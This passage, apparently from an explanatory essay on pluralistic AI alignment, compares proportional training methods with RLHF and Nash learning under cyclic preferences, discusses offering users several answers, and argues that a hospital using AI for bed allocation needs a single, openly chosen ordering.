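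In the running example, the limits are 40% for A, 35% for B and 25% for C, which match the groups' sizes exactly. In the 51–49 example, the limits are 51%, 49% and 49%, so the method gives A about 34% and the other two about 33% each. The method therefore represents the population with a cycle perfectly but the one without a cycle badly.

Deleting the comparisons between C and A in the running example would raise A's limit to 65%. The method would then give A 52%, B 28% and C 20%. In this case, removing the cycle does narrow the model's answers, to the disadvantage of the 60% of annotators whose favourite is B or C.

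Kim and colleagues tested the proportional method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Each film's chance of being recommended was at least 49% of the share of people who ranked it first, whereas RLHF and Nash learning gave some people's favourites no chance. But people preferred the proportional method's choice to a random film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF and 77% for Nash learning. Kim and colleagues also used the method to fine-tune a small language model for people who wanted different levels of expertise. The corresponding minimum in that test was 14%, barely above the 13% for ordinary DPO.

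Some of the loss is unavoidable, because a rule that always chooses the Condorcet winner gives no chance to other people's favourites and so cannot also answer proportionally. Proportional answers also represent a population better than they serve the individuals in it. In the running example, a user who asks once has a 34.5% chance of getting their first choice and a 33% chance of getting their last. Always giving B would raise the first chance and lower the second.

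### Offering several answers

A chatbot can avoid some of this conflict by letting the user choose. With three possible responses, showing any two of them means nobody has to accept their last choice. In the 51–49 example, showing A and C gives everyone their favourite.

In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) consider a model that generates k answers independently. They prove that suitable training can guarantee that, on average, at least k/(k + 1) of users find one of its answers at least as good as any single rival answer. That is 75% of users with three answers and 90% with nine, and no method can guarantee more in general. The model is trained through a game in which k + 1 players each try to produce an answer that people prefer to all the others' answers.

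With one answer, this is ordinary Nash learning. But generating more answers from a model trained by Nash learning may not help. When there is a Condorcet winner, an answer that a majority prefers to each alternative, the model repeats it, so the guarantee can stay close to 50% however many answers the user sees.

Offering users a choice assumes they can judge which answer is best, which may be harder with medical advice than with a poem. A choice could also let people avoid views they would benefit from hearing. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues limit the number of reward models partly because they worry that extreme personalisation would create echo chambers.

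### The case for one declared ordering

Some decisions allow only one outcome. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to help decide which of three patients gets the last intensive-care bed, and its criteria favour patient A over B, B over C and C over A. If the system compares two patients and then compares the winner with the third, the order of the comparisons decides who gets the bed. Arguably, the hospital owes the patients a single ordering that they can look up in advance, that treats similar cases alike, and that gives them grounds for appeal if staff depart from it.

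Advocates of pluralism accept part of this argument. Sorensen and colleagues say that random variation is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control, and Wu and Bodhwani agree that combining preferences is useful when a system must choose one action. In *Whose Alignment?* (2026), the goal is pluralism between organisations, so that each can have a model that faithfully follows its own decision policy. In one domain, models made similarly accurate decisions even though some followed the policy much more faithfully than others. So the hospital would need to check how the system reaches its decisions as well as what it decides.

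The argument works only if the hospital chose the ordering openly. It would have to explain which criterion gives way when criteria conflict, who decided this and why, and how people can challenge it. A ranking produced by fitting a score to pooled comparisons would not meet this standard, even if it put the patients in the same order. An open process also gives the losing side a chance to reopen the decision, which is the protection Miller thought cycles provided.

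Publishing an ordering doesn't make it fair to everyone. A hospital could publicly adopt the ranking that 51% of people support and leave the other 49% with their worst outcome every time. But the hospital can apply a single ordering without deleting anyone's comparisons. It can give the ordering to the system as an instruction and keep the preferences that the ordering overrules, so that whoever next revises the policy can see who disagreed and about what.
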